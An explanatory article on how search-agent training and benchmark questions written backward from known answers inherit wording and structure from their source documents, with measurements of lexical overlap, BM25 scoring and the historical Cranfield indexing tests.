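# Shortcuts agents learn when training tasks are generated backward from known answers

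## What is a task built backward from its answer?

A search agent is a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that queries a search engine, reads the results and decides when to answer. Developers train and test these agents on large collections of questions. For many of these questions, a person or another language model first picked a fact or a document and then wrote a question that it answers. A backward-built task is a question written this way. Its source document is the document the question writer was looking at, which contains the answer.

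For *Natural Questions*, Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues collected queries that people had typed into Google and matched each one with a Wikipedia page. One query reads "what color was john wilkes booth's hair". The paragraph that answers it says that some critics called Booth, the actor who shot Abraham Lincoln, the handsomest man in America, and that he was lean and athletic, with jet-black hair. A writer who started from that paragraph and needed a question with the same answer might ask, "What color was the hair of the lean, athletic actor whom critics called the handsomest man in America?" Both questions lead to "jet-black", but the person who typed the query knew Booth's name and wanted to know his hair color, while the writer took most of the question from the paragraph that contains the answer.

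Question-answering researchers noticed this pattern before today's search agents existed. The survey *QA Dataset Explosion* (2021) separates information-seeking questions, whose askers want to know the answer, from probing questions, which exam writers and crowd workers write to test somebody else, though it says the line is often blurry. *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering* (Lee, Chang and Toutanova, 2019) gives examples of both. In one, a real searcher asks which airport is closer to downtown Houston. In another, a crowd worker who has been given a paragraph to read asks which other AAA auto club, besides the Automobile Club of Southern California, "chose to simplify the divide", which nobody would type without having just read about a divide.

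The crowd worker's question comes from *SQuAD* (2016), a reading-comprehension dataset. To limit copying, *SQuAD* encouraged workers to use their own words, repeated the reminder above every paragraph and disabled copy-and-paste. Kwiatkowski and colleagues observe that the workers still often borrowed part of the paragraph. *TyDi QA* (Clark, Choi and colleagues, 2020) explains why instructions may not be enough. People who have not seen the answer leave their questions open to interpretation ("What is sugar made from?" could be about chemistry or plants), and no text has primed them to repeat its words and grammar.

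Language models have a version of this problem even without a document, because they already know a lot about most topics. In *The "Curse of Knowledge" in LLM Query Simulation*, Ma, Wanyan and colleagues (2026) describe an information-access boundary, meaning that before searching, a person has only their own situation and prior knowledge. A worried traveler might look up mad cow disease symptoms in humans, but a model playing that traveler wrote a query about "variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob", a term the traveler would more plausibly learn from the results.

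### Why developers start from the answer

Starting from a question and looking for its answer is expensive, and much of the work is wasted. For Natural Questions, annotators read a Wikipedia page for each query and found a passage that answered it only 49% of the time. A developer who starts from the answer avoids this problem. Grading is also simple, since a program can compare the agent's final answer with the stored one.

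Difficulty is another reason to build tasks backward. Some search agents train on Natural Questions, but Thakur, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *ORBIT* that one or two searches can usually answer questions of that sort. For questions that take many searches, they consider the burden on human annotators impractically high, so they had a language model with web access write questions starting from the titles of Wikipedia pages. Using a free chat interface, they generated 44,100 question-answer pairs in two to three months and kept about 20,000 after checking. Lee and colleagues (2019) had already conceded, in discussing human-written datasets, that such methods are necessary at scale, whatever biases they bring.

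### How a search agent works and learns

One of the ORBIT questions asks for the exact runtime of a 2017 animated film set inside a smartphone's messaging application. It adds clues about the director's earlier sequels, the hero's malfunctioning face, a sitcom actor in the cast and the studio's later Oscar. An agent begins by writing out some reasoning about what to look for. It then issues a query, reads what comes back, reasons again and perhaps opens a page, and it repeats this cycle until it has identified *The Emoji Movie* and found the runtime, 86 minutes. The full record of queries, results, reasoning and answer is a trajectory. In the notation of Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, a trajectory is

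τ = (x, a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂, …, a_T, o_T, ŷ)

where x is the question, each a is an action by the agent (its reasoning can count as part of this), each o is the result that the search tool returns, and ŷ is the final answer.

Developers use such records in two main ways. In imitation, or supervised fine-tuning, a capable "teacher" model first solves the questions, and the agent learns to predict the teacher's reasoning and actions step by step. Developers usually want trajectories that ended in a correct answer. For example, the pipeline in *Avoiding What Your Teacher Already Knows* (2026) checks the teacher's final answer before adding the trajectory to the training data. A fairly small collection can be enough. In *OpenSeeker* (2026), Du, Ye and colleagues trained a competitive agent by imitation alone on 11,700 examples.

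In reinforcement learning, the agent has no teacher to copy. It attempts each question several times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the behavior in the higher-scoring attempts more likely. Thakur and colleagues used eight attempts per question and an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the final answer is right. As Tao and colleagues stress, this one signal applies to the whole trajectory, including useless steps, and a right answer reached without understanding receives the same reward as one reached with it. Many developers combine imitation and reinforcement learning. *SearchArt* (2026), from a team at Huawei Cloud, starts with imitation, continues with reinforcement learning, and scores the quality of the process as well as the outcome.

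### The BrowseComp recipe

The best-known backward-built test of search agents is BrowseComp, a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) of 1,266 human-written questions that Wei and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2025. *LAKEQA* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as the reverse of ordinary question writing. The writer starts with a known fact, which will be the answer, and adds constraints until no other answer fits. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (Allabadi, Bradbury and Malof, 2025) gives the same account, with an object as the answer and a set of properties that together identify it. One BrowseComp question is to name a short-lived television series of the 1990s whose cast included an actor born in Tennessee, another who had immigrated from the Caribbean, and a third whose father spent over thirty years in law enforcement. Each clue fits many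 people, but the combination is supposed to fit only one show. Anyone can check a proposed title by looking up the cast, but the clues offer no obvious place to start the search.

The writers then had to show that the question was hard. They ran up to five simple searches and checked that none revealed the answer. They also confirmed that ChatGPT, with and without browsing, and an early version of OpenAI's Deep Research agent all failed to find it. If another person could find the answer within ten minutes, the writers added constraints.

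Zhou, Leon and colleagues (2025) followed the same approach for the Chinese web in *BrowseComp-ZH* and reported how many questions their checks removed. Ten annotators, all with a master's degree or a doctorate, tried three keyword combinations per question on each of three search engines and revised any question whose answer appeared on the first page of results. When two web-connected models kept answering a question with little effort, the annotators revised that question too, sometimes by disguising telltale words. After these revisions, there were 480 questions. The team dropped 76 that annotators solved within ten minutes when they swapped questions with one another, and another 115 for which a search found a rival answer that also met every constraint. The final benchmark has 289 questions.

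Checks like these remove questions that a few keywords would give away, but they establish only that a question was hard for the search engines and models of early 2025. That difficulty has not lasted. *K-BROWSECOMP* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), a Korean counterpart to BrowseComp, cites a reported score of 84.4% on BrowseComp for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. We cannot tell from the checks how much of such a rise comes from better searching and how much from learning what questions of this type look like.

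### A typical synthetic pipeline

Human writers are too slow to produce enough training data, so developers have language models build tasks backward from answers. The OpenSeeker pipeline is a fairly typical example. It starts from a random web page and follows its links to collect a group of connected pages. A model picks out the central theme of the starting page, which becomes the answer, and extracts the people, places and things related to it, along with the relationships between them. A model then writes a question that is supposed to require following several of those relationships.

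The next step is obfuscation, which replaces names, dates and numbers in a question with vaguer but true descriptions. Du and colleagues justify this step by saying that agents often use specific keywords to search for the answer directly and skip the reasoning. Whether trained agents behave this way is a separate question that needs evidence. Human writers also obfuscate questions. When a question for LakeQA, a benchmark built on public data files, contained the dataset name "vadir-incidents", Wang and colleagues had their annotators replace it with "violent incidents in New York City public schools". This hides the name, but the annotators took such descriptions from the document's own metadata, so the new wording still comes from the source.

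Finally, the OpenSeeker pipeline applies two filters. It first has a strong model try the question without tools, and drops the question if the model answers correctly, since memory alone was enough. It then gives the same model the extracted facts and drops the question if the answer is wrong, since the chain of facts is probably broken.

Other pipelines build questions from different sources. *DeepDive* (2025) replaces web links with random walks through a knowledge graph, a database of entities and their relations. SearchArt starts with obscure entities that a model is unlikely to have memorized and sends an agent onto the web to find facts about them. The more important differences are in how the pipelines filter questions. A question that takes a single search can pass a no-tools filter. The pipeline in the *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) is stricter and drops whatever a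 baseline model can solve with search tools. In *Bathys* (2026), one agent attempts each question repeatedly to estimate how often it succeeds, while another looks for rival answers. A repair stage then weakens clues that reveal too much, and the pipeline discards questions that still fail.

Even the strict filters catch only the easy routes that the filtering model already takes. They could miss an easy route that an agent discovers only after thousands of similar questions.

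### Overlap, artifacts and shortcuts

Lexical overlap is the share of a question's content words that also appear in the source document:

overlap = (content words of the question that appear in the source) ÷ (all content words of the question)

The content words in the Booth query are "color", "john", "wilkes", "booth's" and "hair". The answering paragraph contains two of the five (counting "Booth" as a match), an overlap of 40%. The invented question has ten content words, and eight of them are in the paragraph, an overlap of 80%. These figures depend on how much text counts as the source, since the full Wikipedia page certainly contains "John Wilkes". Some overlap is also unavoidable, because a person who wants to know about Booth has to mention him.

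Word overlap between a question and a document affects how easily a search engine finds the document. BM25, a standard ranking formula, scores documents by the query words they contain and gives rare words more weight, so repeating a document's unusual words in the question raises its rank. A dense retriever compares learned numerical representations of the query and document instead of exact words, so it depends less on shared vocabulary, though shared vocabulary may still affect its results.

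A shortcut is any route to the right answer that skips the work the task was meant to require. One kind is surface matching, which means finding an answer by reusing the question's words or form without working out what information is needed. Another is relying on a single distinctive clue. In the *Emoji Movie* question, an agent could identify the film from the clue about the smartphone alone, then look up its runtime. Thakur and colleagues estimate that their questions take four to five reasoning steps, but they count the statements needed to verify an answer, and finding the answer may take fewer steps.

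A dataset artifact is a pattern that comes from how a dataset was made and predicts the answer, but is not part of the skill tested. While building ORBIT, Thakur and colleagues found that changing the example in their prompt kept the model from overusing years and other numbers as answers. Without that change, an agent could have gained points by guessing years. High overlap is also an artifact when it identifies the source document more reliably than a real searcher's words would.

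Not every trace of a dataset's origin is a shortcut. In K-BrowseComp, Lee and colleagues found that a simple classifier could distinguish machine-written questions from human-written ones by text alone, scoring 0.887 where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The machine-written questions therefore have a recognizable style, though part of the difference may come from subject matter and length, since they are longer and lean much more toward science. The result does not show that the style gives away any answers.

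### Three claims that are easy to run together

Clark and colleagues warned in 2020 that high lexical overlap is a typical artifact, that machine-learning systems can exploit it, and that this inflates their performance. The argument is plausible, but each of these three claims needs its own evidence.

The claim that the data contain overlap is about text, so anyone with the questions and their source documents can test it by counting, without running an agent.

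Counting shared words can't show that agents learn to exploit the overlap, because an agent might train on questions full of borrowed wording and still learn to search sensibly. Useful behavioral evidence would be a change in how the agent words its queries over the course of training, or a drop in its success when someone rewords the questions without changing the facts.

The claim that overlap inflates scores is about measurement. It means that an agent appears more skilled on the benchmark than it would on questions from people who don't know the answer. This could happen even if training never taught the agent to copy words from the question into its searches. If a question contains rare words from its source document, BM25 can use them to find the document for any agent that pastes the question into the search box. An agent that did learn to copy those words could also have a score that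 isn't inflated. On a benchmark with the telltale words removed, it should score worse than its other abilities would suggest.

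## What does a question take over from the document it was written from?

A question most visibly takes over wording from its source document, and the shared words are easy to count. It also takes over structure, meaning which facts it mentions, how they connect, and the assurance that an answer exists. Obfuscation can remove most of the shared wording but leaves much of the structure in place.

### How to measure shared wording

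Suppose a source document contains the invented sentence "The old mill on Harrow Lane burned down in 1921 after lightning struck its roof." A writer looking at it might ask, "When did lightning strike the old mill on Harrow Lane?" After obfuscation, the question might become, "In what year did bad weather destroy a place for grinding grain?" The table compares both versions with the source sentence.

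| Measure | Original question | Obfuscated question |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all question words found in the source | 7 of 10 (70%) | 1 of 12 (8%) |
| Share of content words found in the source | 5 of 6 (83%) | 0 of 7 (0%) |
| Longest shared word sequence | 6 words | 1 word |
| Jaccard similarity | 7 ÷ 18 (0.39) | 1 ÷ 26 (0.04) |

Jaccard similarity is the number of different words that appear in both texts, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. If Q is the set of words in the question and D is the set of words in the document, then

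Jaccard similarity = |Q ∩ D| ÷ |Q ∪ D|

These measures suit different purposes. Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2021), in *Can Question Generation Debias Question Answering Models?*, count every word in the question, because even shared function words such as "in" can help a model find the answer. The longest shared sequence is better for detecting copied phrases, since two texts on the same subject will share many single words even without copying. Jaccard similarity suits texts of similar length. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) uses it to compare human documents with a language model's rewrites of them. It is less useful for comparing a question with a full page, because a ten-word question copied entirely from a page with 500 different words would score only 0.02.

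Measured overlap also depends on whether different forms of a word count as a match. The table counts "strike" and "struck" as different words, and treating them as the same would raise the original question's content-word overlap to 100%. The effect is larger in languages with many word endings. For *PolQA*, Rybak, Przybyła and Ogrodniczuk (2022) collected Polish quiz questions and had annotators search freely for passages that answered them. On average, 15.5% of a question's words appeared in the passage in the same form. Reducing every word to its dictionary form raised the share to 35.6%.

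In PolQA, the questions existed before anyone looked for the passages, so nobody could have copied from them. Still, when BM25 picked the initial candidates, the dictionary-form overlap between questions and the passages that answered them rose from 35.6% to 51.5%. High overlap therefore doesn't prove that a question writer borrowed words, because a search engine that matches words favors passages that share them with the question. This is less of a concern for backward-built tasks, where the source document comes first, but it complicates comparisons with questions from real searchers.

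### Human writers with the answer in view

In 2019, Lee and colleagues sorted five question datasets by what the question writers knew. The questions in Natural Questions, WebQuestions and CuratedTrec come from people using search engines, who knew neither the answer nor the document containing it. The trivia writers whose questions make up TriviaQA knew the answer. The crowd workers who wrote SQuAD's questions knew the answer and had the paragraph containing it in front of them.

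Lee and colleagues say that question writers who know the answer tend to add hints. One TriviaQA question asks what L. Frank Baum, "author of The Wonderful Wizard of Oz", called his home in Hollywood. Someone who was simply curious about Baum's house would have little reason to mention the book. Lee and colleagues also say that writers who can see the document as well produce "artificially large lexical overlap" between the question and the document. They reasonably infer this from how people wrote the questions, but they didn't count the shared words.

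Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020), in *Beat the AI*, measured how much wording questions share with their passages. They gave people *SQuAD* passages and asked for questions that a reading-comprehension model would get wrong, using three models of increasing strength to produce three datasets. The longest word sequence that a question shares with its passage averages 3.0 words in *SQuAD* and 2.2, 2.1 and 2.0 words in the new datasets, although the questions are about the same length. The instructions told workers to avoid words from the paragraph, but *SQuAD* had also encouraged workers to use their own words. The drop therefore probably came more from having to beat the models, which did better on questions that stayed close to the text.

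Bartolo and colleagues also read 100 questions from each dataset. For 57% of the *SQuAD* questions, the passage stated the answer in nearly the same words as the question. The figure was 8% for the questions written against the weakest model. It was 42% for Natural Questions, even though the people who searched with those questions hadn't seen the page. The right baseline for a backward-built dataset is therefore the overlap in real searches, which is well above zero.

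### When a language model writes the question

Shinoda and colleagues examined four question generators from 2018 to 2021 and found that the questions they all produced overlapped more with the source passages than the human-written *SQuAD* questions used to train them. One passage describes how businesses and hospitals use iPods. A human writer asked, "Aside from recreational use, in what other arena have iPods found use?", which shares 4 of its 14 words and punctuation marks with the passage. For the same answer, a generator wrote, "The iPod has been accepted as what kind of device?", which shares 7 of 11. Shinoda and colleagues suggest that developers encouraged this copying by pursuing high scores on BLEU, which measures similarity to human-written questions. Because the human questions in *SQuAD* already borrowed heavily from the passages, copying from a passage was a good way to match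 them.

*Expand, Highlight, Generate* (Askari, Aliannejadi and colleagues, 2023) reports an even larger gap. Queries that a small language model wrote from documents averaged 6.78 words, of which 6.54 (about 96%) also appeared in the document. Human queries in Natural Questions averaged 9.15 words, of which 3.20 (35%) did.

These generators were much weaker than current models, which are better at following an instruction to avoid the source's wording. *OBLIQ-IR* (Abdalla, Abdallah et al., 2026) used a 27-billion-parameter model to write training queries in two steps. The model first described an abstract property of a document, such as the reasoning technique in a mathematical solution or the stance behind a tweet. It then wrote a query for documents with the same property, and was told to avoid the source's names and rare words. Names leaked into only 1.7% to 6.4% of the queries, depending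 on the task. On three of the four tasks, the queries' lexical overlap was comparable to that of queries in the target benchmark.

So a developer can get rid of a lot of shared wording by asking. But Abdalla and colleagues had an easier job than most developers of search-agent tasks, because many documents could satisfy each of their queries. A question with exactly one right answer has to be more specific, and specific details are the most likely to include distinctive words.

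### Terms a searcher wouldn't know yet

Overlap measures can't show whether a real searcher might have used an unusual word found in a question. Ma and colleagues designed a method to check this. They used UQV100, a collection of 100 search topics, each with a short backstory describing somebody's situation and what they want to know. 263 crowd workers had read these backstories and written 10,835 queries without seeing any search results. Ma and colleagues had eight language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek write queries for the same topics under five prompts, which gave them 77,004 queries to analyze.

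They broke each query into concepts, meaning names, phrases and content words, and assigned each concept to the first of four "provenance zones" that fit:

- Backstory-supported concepts appear in the backstory.
- Human-central concepts don't, but at least 10% of the workers on that topic used them.
- Human-tail concepts came from at least one worker, but fewer than 10%.
- Candidate answer-side concepts are absent from the backstory and from every worker's query, but are prominent in documents that answer the topic.

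The last zone is the suspicious one. "Variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob" belongs there, since no worker used the term but it is common in pages about the disease. An odd word that one worker happened to choose goes into the human tail instead. Generic terms with no support from the backstory or the workers drop out of the calculation. Concepts that fit nowhere stay in the total, so that leaving them out can't exaggerate the problem. The intrusion rate is then

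intrusion rate = (candidate answer-side concepts) ÷ (all non-generic concepts)

Across all the queries, the rate was 7.40%, and answer-side concepts turned up in 97 of the 100 topics. It varied by prompt:

| Prompt | Material from relevant documents | Intrusion rate |
|---|---|---|
| Write as a domain expert | None | 5.60% |
| Avoid concepts the backstory doesn't support | None | 6.28% |
| No special instruction | None | 6.84% |
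| Backstory plus document excerpts | Excerpts | 8.02% |
| Backstory plus key document terms | Ten terms | 10.16% |

Three of the five prompts included no document, yet their rates were roughly half to nine-tenths of the rates for prompts with document material. The models presumably drew on what they had learned in training. Hiding the source document from a model while it writes a question would therefore help, but the model still wouldn't write like someone who doesn't know the answer.

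Prompting didn't solve the problem either. The expert prompt has the lowest rate in the table only because its longer queries diluted the rate, averaging 17.9 words compared with 12.2 under no special instruction. The proportion of queries with at least one answer-side concept rose from 33.5% to 41.5%. Telling the model to avoid unsupported concepts brought that proportion down to 20.7%. Topic accounted for about 67% of the variation in the intrusion rate, while prompt and model accounted for less than 1% each.

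Three annotators checked whether a searcher could already have known 220 of the flagged concepts, looking only at the backstory, the query and the concept. They judged that 45.5% would require research, which fell short of the 50% threshold that Ma and colleagues had set in advance. Adding the concepts that somebody might know from personal experience brings the figure to 68.2%. If those proportions held for every flagged concept, the overall intrusion rate would be between 3.4% and 5.0% instead of 7.40%. This correction is rough because the sample wasn't a simple random one. The automatic method could also miss cases, because nobody has judged the relevance of every document in the collection.

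Ma and colleagues also tried language models as annotators and found them too lenient. Six models labeled between 16% and 32% of the concepts that people said would require research as common knowledge. A model asked to check its own questions for giveaway terms will probably miss some.

Filtering worked much better than prompting. For each topic, Ma and colleagues collected between 455 and 770 machine-written queries and selected the one with the fewest answer-side concepts. For 99 of the 100 topics, the selected query had none. But the filter requires dozens of human queries on the same topic for comparison, which a developer inventing new tasks usually doesn't have.

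Intrusion had little practical effect on evaluation. Researchers often use machine-written queries to compare search engines, and Ma and colleagues tested whether the intrusion rate predicted how the results would differ. After they accounted for the prompt and query length, the intrusion rate explained less than 2% of the variance in evaluation scores, although deleting answer-side terms from an individual query hurt its results more than deleting random words. This finding may not carry over to backward-built tasks. A typical UQV100 topic has nearly a hundred relevant documents, so one revealing term changes little, but the same term might lead straight to the source document when a task has only one.

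### Structure that survives rewording

The obfuscated question about the mill shares almost no words with its source, but many mills have burned down in bad weather, so the answer is no longer unique. To fix this, the writer would have to add clues, perhaps about the street, the owner or what replaced the mill. The obvious place to find them is the source document, which the writer already has open.

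A real search may have no answer, or more than one. Rybak and colleagues consider over 80% of a collection of 10,000 questions, taken from Natural Questions and translated into other languages including Polish, unsuitable for training a question-answering system, because the question has no answer, is ambiguous or needs a long explanation. Someone building a task backward avoids all of these cases. In a typical example, *SAGE* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) instructs its question-writing model to write questions with short, unique answers and to avoid "how" and "why" questions. An agent trained only on such tasks would never need to conclude that the information doesn't exist, or that the question has two reasonable answers.

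The clues also tend to be facts that a page lists about its subject. One question in *SAGE* asks for the death date of an actor who sang in a 1944 film that was the composer Naushad's first musical success. A revised version adds that the actor was born in Gujranwala. Biographies usually give birth and death details together, so an agent that opens the right page can probably confirm the birthplace and find the death date there. The added clue may therefore not require any more searching.

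A writer working down a page may also keep its facts in order, for example by going from someone's birthplace to their career and then their death. This is plausible, but finding out how common it is would require comparing questions with their source pages. Obfuscation wouldn't change the order, because it replaces each detail in place.

### Planned steps that turn out to be unnecessary

Xu and colleagues ran into these structural problems while trying to control how many searches a question takes. Their pipeline starts from a random Wikipedia passage and a target of three to seven searches. A language model reads the passage, searches for related information, and writes a question and answer. A search agent then attempts the question four times. The question passes if at least one attempt reaches the stored answer and every successful attempt used at least the target number of searches.

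Only 18% of first drafts passed. For another 53%, the agent could reproduce the answer, but with fewer searches than the writer had planned. In the remaining 29%, none of the agent's four attempts matched the stored answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash was both the writer and the search agent, so the agent didn't find shorter routes by being more capable than the writer.

To find out why some questions were too easy, Xu and colleagues had Gemini compare the writer's trajectory with the agent's. In 35% of cases, several of the required facts were in the same document. In another 21%, a single query retrieved facts from different documents that the writer had expected to require several searches. The other categories were "overly specific question" (31%) and "superficial complexity" (13%). These percentages are approximate because they rest on a language model's judgment. They also depend on the search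 tool, which returned three passages per query. A tool that returned more might have let the agent skip even more of the planned steps.

The pipeline then gives the writer both trajectories to improve the question. One draft asks when Sir Frank Whittle, a jet-engine pioneer honored at the Midlands Air Museum, received his knighthood. The museum clue is useless because the question names Whittle. The revision asks for the military retirement date of the figure whose heritage center is in the museum next to the former Electric Railway Museum site. An agent now has to identify the museum before it can identify Whittle.

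Other revisions added length without adding much work. One draft asked when the soccer club Tottenham Hotspur won its first major trophy. The revised question asks for the date of the replay in which the club won that trophy. It adds that a player who had scored in every round helped the club win, and that the club had by then become a limited company under a chairman who served until 1943. Because the question still names the club and mentions its first major trophy, an agent could look up the date without identifying the player or the chairman.

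After three rounds of feedback, 50% of the questions passed, and 37% were still correct but too easy. When failed questions were instead thrown away and replaced with new drafts, also for three rounds, 47% passed. Most of the improvement therefore came from having an agent attempt the questions, and comparatively little from telling the writer what went wrong.

Xu and colleagues also trained a small search agent, based on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, on different versions of the data. After training on first-draft questions, it correctly answered 33.6% of test questions from the same pipeline and 29.0% of questions from FRAMES, a human-written benchmark. After training on questions revised through two rounds of feedback, it scored 38.1% and 32.3%. The FRAMES difference could easily be chance, because the test used only 300 questions. A third round made the training questions even harder,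 but the agent's scores fell to 34.1% and 28.1%, close to its first-draft results.

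## How much does shared wording help a search engine?

Borrowed wording can help an agent find the source document, but how much it helps depends on how the search engine ranks documents and how many other documents contain the same words.

### How BM25 scores a document

BM25 calculates a score for each word in the query and adds these scores together. For a query Q and a document D, one common version of the formula is

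score(Q, D) = Σ IDF(w) × f × (k₁ + 1) ÷ [f + k₁ × (1 − b + b × |D| ÷ L)]

where the sum runs over the words w in the query, and

IDF(w) = ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) ÷ (n + 0.5))

The symbols have the following meanings:

- f is the number of times the word occurs in the document.
- |D| is the length of the document, and L is the average length in the collection.
- k₁ controls how much extra credit a document gets for repeating a word.
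- b controls how much the formula marks down long documents, which contain more words of every kind.
- IDF, short for inverse document frequency, gives rare words more weight. N is the number of documents in the collection, and n is the number that contain the word.

If a query word doesn't occur in the document, f is zero and the word adds nothing to the score. BM25 therefore can't find a passage that shares no words with the question, as Rybak and colleagues point out.

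Developers choose k₁ and b by trying different values. Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues settled on k₁ = 0.9 and b = 0.4 for searching Wikipedia in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (2020). With those values, a second occurrence of a word in a document of average length raises the word's contribution by 31%, and repetition can never raise it by more than 90%. In a document twice the average length, a single occurrence counts for about 16% less.

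Rarity has a much larger effect. Suppose a collection has 1,000 documents, all of average length. A word found in 2 of them has a weight of ln(1 + 998.5 ÷ 2.5), or about 5.99. A word found in 200 of them has a weight of ln(1 + 800.5 ÷ 200.5), or about 1.61. A word that occurs once in a document of average length adds exactly its weight to the score, because the rest of the formula equals 1. A question that shares two rare words with its source document gives that document a score of about 12. A paraphrase that shares only two common words with it gives a score of about 3.2. Repeating the common words in the document wouldn't make up the difference, because with k₁ = 0.9 each can add at most about 3.1.

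An agent receives only a ranked list, so its chance of finding the source document depends on how many other documents score as high. At most two documents can contain both rare words, so the source document will be first or tied for first. If the two common words are spread independently through the collection, about 40 documents will contain both. An agent that reads five of those 40 at random would have a one in eight chance of finding the source document. Obfuscation makes keyword search harder by replacing rare words with common ones.

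### The Cranfield dispute

Researchers were arguing about this advantage decades before search agents existed. In the late 1950s, Cyril Cleverdon, the librarian of the College of Aeronautics at Cranfield in England, began comparing four systems for indexing scientific papers: a conventional library classification, an alphabetical subject index, a "facet" classification that builds categories by combining elements, and the Uniterm system, which labels each paper with single words. According to Cleverdon (1991), *The Significance of the Cranfield Tests on Index Languages*, staff indexed 18,000 papers on aeronautical engineering under all four systems. Several hundred people at 58 organizations supplied about 1,200 questions, each based on one paper in the collection, and a search succeeded if it found that paper.

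The facet classification found 73.8% of the papers, the library classification 75.6%, the subject index 81.5% and Uniterm 82%. The staff traced most of the failures to human error and only about one in twenty to the indexing system. Cleverdon concluded that the choice of system made little difference.

Critics soon objected to the questions. The National Bureau of Standards' *Evaluation of Information Systems* (1967), a collection of abstracts, summarizes the main reviews. John O'Connor noted in 1961 that the questions were probably worded unusually like the papers, and so perhaps like the index entries too. This similarity might help some indexes more than others. Allen Kent complained that many questions came from a paper's title or first few sentences, although a real searcher hasn't seen the paper yet.

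Don Swanson of the University of Chicago tried to measure the problem by comparing the wording of 100 of the questions with the titles of their source papers. He roughly estimated that simple statistical matching of question to title would have found about 85% of the papers without bringing up many irrelevant ones. That was higher than the score of any of the four systems. Swanson argued that the design had almost guaranteed the results, because if each index included the language of the titles, all four should succeed about equally often, however they organized the rest. The same argument could explain why spending more than four minutes on indexing a paper brought no improvement, since a few minutes are enough to index a title. Cleverdon and Keen later reported in *Aslib Cranfield Research Project* that searching on title words alone could find 97% of the source papers in the same experiment,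 though nobody knew how many irrelevant papers it would also bring up.

John Sharp's objection drew on a follow-up test. In it, Cleverdon's team compared a facet index made at Cranfield with an index of metallurgical literature at Western Reserve University in Ohio. This time, people also judged which other papers were relevant to each question. The table shows recall, the share of relevant papers that a search finds.

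| Papers counted as relevant | Western Reserve | Cranfield |
|---|---|---|
| Source papers only | 82.4% | 90.3% |
| Source papers and others equally relevant | 81.4% | 85.3% |
| Partly relevant papers as well | 75.8% | 69.5% |

Cranfield's lead shrank and then reversed as the test moved away from source papers. Sharp considered the last row the most realistic because someone had judged those additional papers after the question was written. Sharp concluded that "the source document principle should be dropped."

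However, the reversal doesn't show that borrowed wording caused Cranfield's lead. Partly relevant papers are harder to find whatever words the question uses. The Western Reserve indexers also recorded more of each paper's content, which would help a search find marginal papers, along with many irrelevant ones. Only 17.7% of the papers retrieved from their index were at least partly relevant, compared with 33.7% for Cranfield's.

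Cleverdon's defense was mainly practical. Cleverdon thought that neither Swanson nor anyone else had proposed another workable way around the problem of deciding which papers are relevant. In an earlier comparison of two indexing systems, the two teams met to review their results, and at the end of the second day they were still arguing about what the first question meant. This was probably a 1953 test at a US military agency, in which two groups indexed the same 15,000 documents and answered 98 requests. One group rejected 1,089 of the reports that the other had found, and the other rejected 488. A source document avoids such arguments because everyone can agree in advance that it answers the question. Developers of search-agent tasks like source documents for much the same reason.

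Cleverdon's team repeated the test on a working index at an industrial company to find out how far the artificial design had influenced the results. Searches there found the source document for 161 of 186 questions, and the reasons for the failures were similar to those in the original test. But the repeat test also used source documents, so it couldn't show whether using them had distorted the results.

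Sparck Jones gave a better answer to Swanson in *The Cranfield tests*. Nobody had shown that questions based on source documents look or behave differently from ordinary ones. Swanson had described how the bias could have made the four systems look alike, but that didn't mean it had. Many later tests with different designs also found little difference between indexing systems. Sparck Jones still considered the possible effect of source documents a serious question.

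This reply is a better defense of Cleverdon's comparison than of the scores. The later tests suggest that the four systems were about equally good, but they don't show whether the systems would have found 74 to 82% of the papers if the questions had come from people who hadn't seen those papers. Swanson's title matching is a good reason to doubt that they would have. Borrowed wording could have raised all four scores by similar amounts and left the comparison more or less intact.

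For the second Cranfield project, the team changed how it judged answers. It asked roughly 200 authors of recent papers to state the question their research addressed and to rate how relevant each work they had cited was to that question. These cited works made up the new collection of 1,400 documents. Six students then spent three months checking the collection against 279 questions for relevant documents the authors hadn't listed, and sent possible ones to the authors for a decision. Cleverdon, Mills and Keen explain in *ASLIB Cranfield Research Project* that the team deleted the document on which each question was based before counting the results.

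Robertson (2008) points out in *On the history of evaluation in IR* that the questions still came from people who had a particular paper in mind. The questions probably also shared some technical vocabulary with the cited works, which might have contributed to the project's surprising main result, that searching on single words almost unchanged from the documents worked best. Sparck Jones later used this collection for a first series of experiments, and during that period she invented the rare-word weighting that BM25 uses. Robertson reports that the weighting also worked on other collections, but that some of her other results from the Cranfield data did not hold up.

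Developers who write a question from one document and then test whether an agent can find that document are largely reusing the design of the first Cranfield project.

### BM25 against dense retrievers

Borrowed wording is more likely to distort a comparison when one system depends on exact words and the other doesn't. The dense retriever that Karpukhin and colleagues built, known as DPR, uses one neural network to turn a question into a list of 768 numbers, and another to do the same for each passage. The score is the dot product of the two lists, meaning that the program multiplies them number by number and adds up the results:

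sim(q, p) = E_Q(q) · E_P(p)

Training adjusts the networks to score a question higher with a passage that answers it than with other passages. Some of those other passages don't contain the answer, but BM25 ranks them highly because they repeat the question's words.

A dense retriever can match "Who is the bad guy in lord of the rings?" with a sentence about an actor "portraying the villain Sauron", because "bad guy" and "villain" have similar representations. It is worse at rare names. DPR, one such retriever, failed to match "Thoros of Myr" in a question about who plays that character in *Game of Thrones*, but BM25 matched it.

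In 2019, Lee and colleagues compared BM25 with their own learned retriever, ORQA, on five datasets, measuring how often the complete system gave exactly the right answer. A year later, Karpukhin and colleagues used the same datasets but measured how often at least one of the top 20 passages contained the answer. The table's two middle columns come from Lee and colleagues, and the two on the right come from Karpukhin and colleagues.

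| Dataset | BM25, right answers | ORQA, right answers | BM25, answer in top 20 | DPR, answer in top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 26.5% | 33.3% | 59.1% | 78.4% |
| WebQuestions | 17.7% | 36.4% | 55.0% | 73.2% |
| CuratedTrec | 21.3% | 30.1% | 70.9% | 79.8% |
| TriviaQA | 47.1% | 45.0% | 66.9% | 79.4% |
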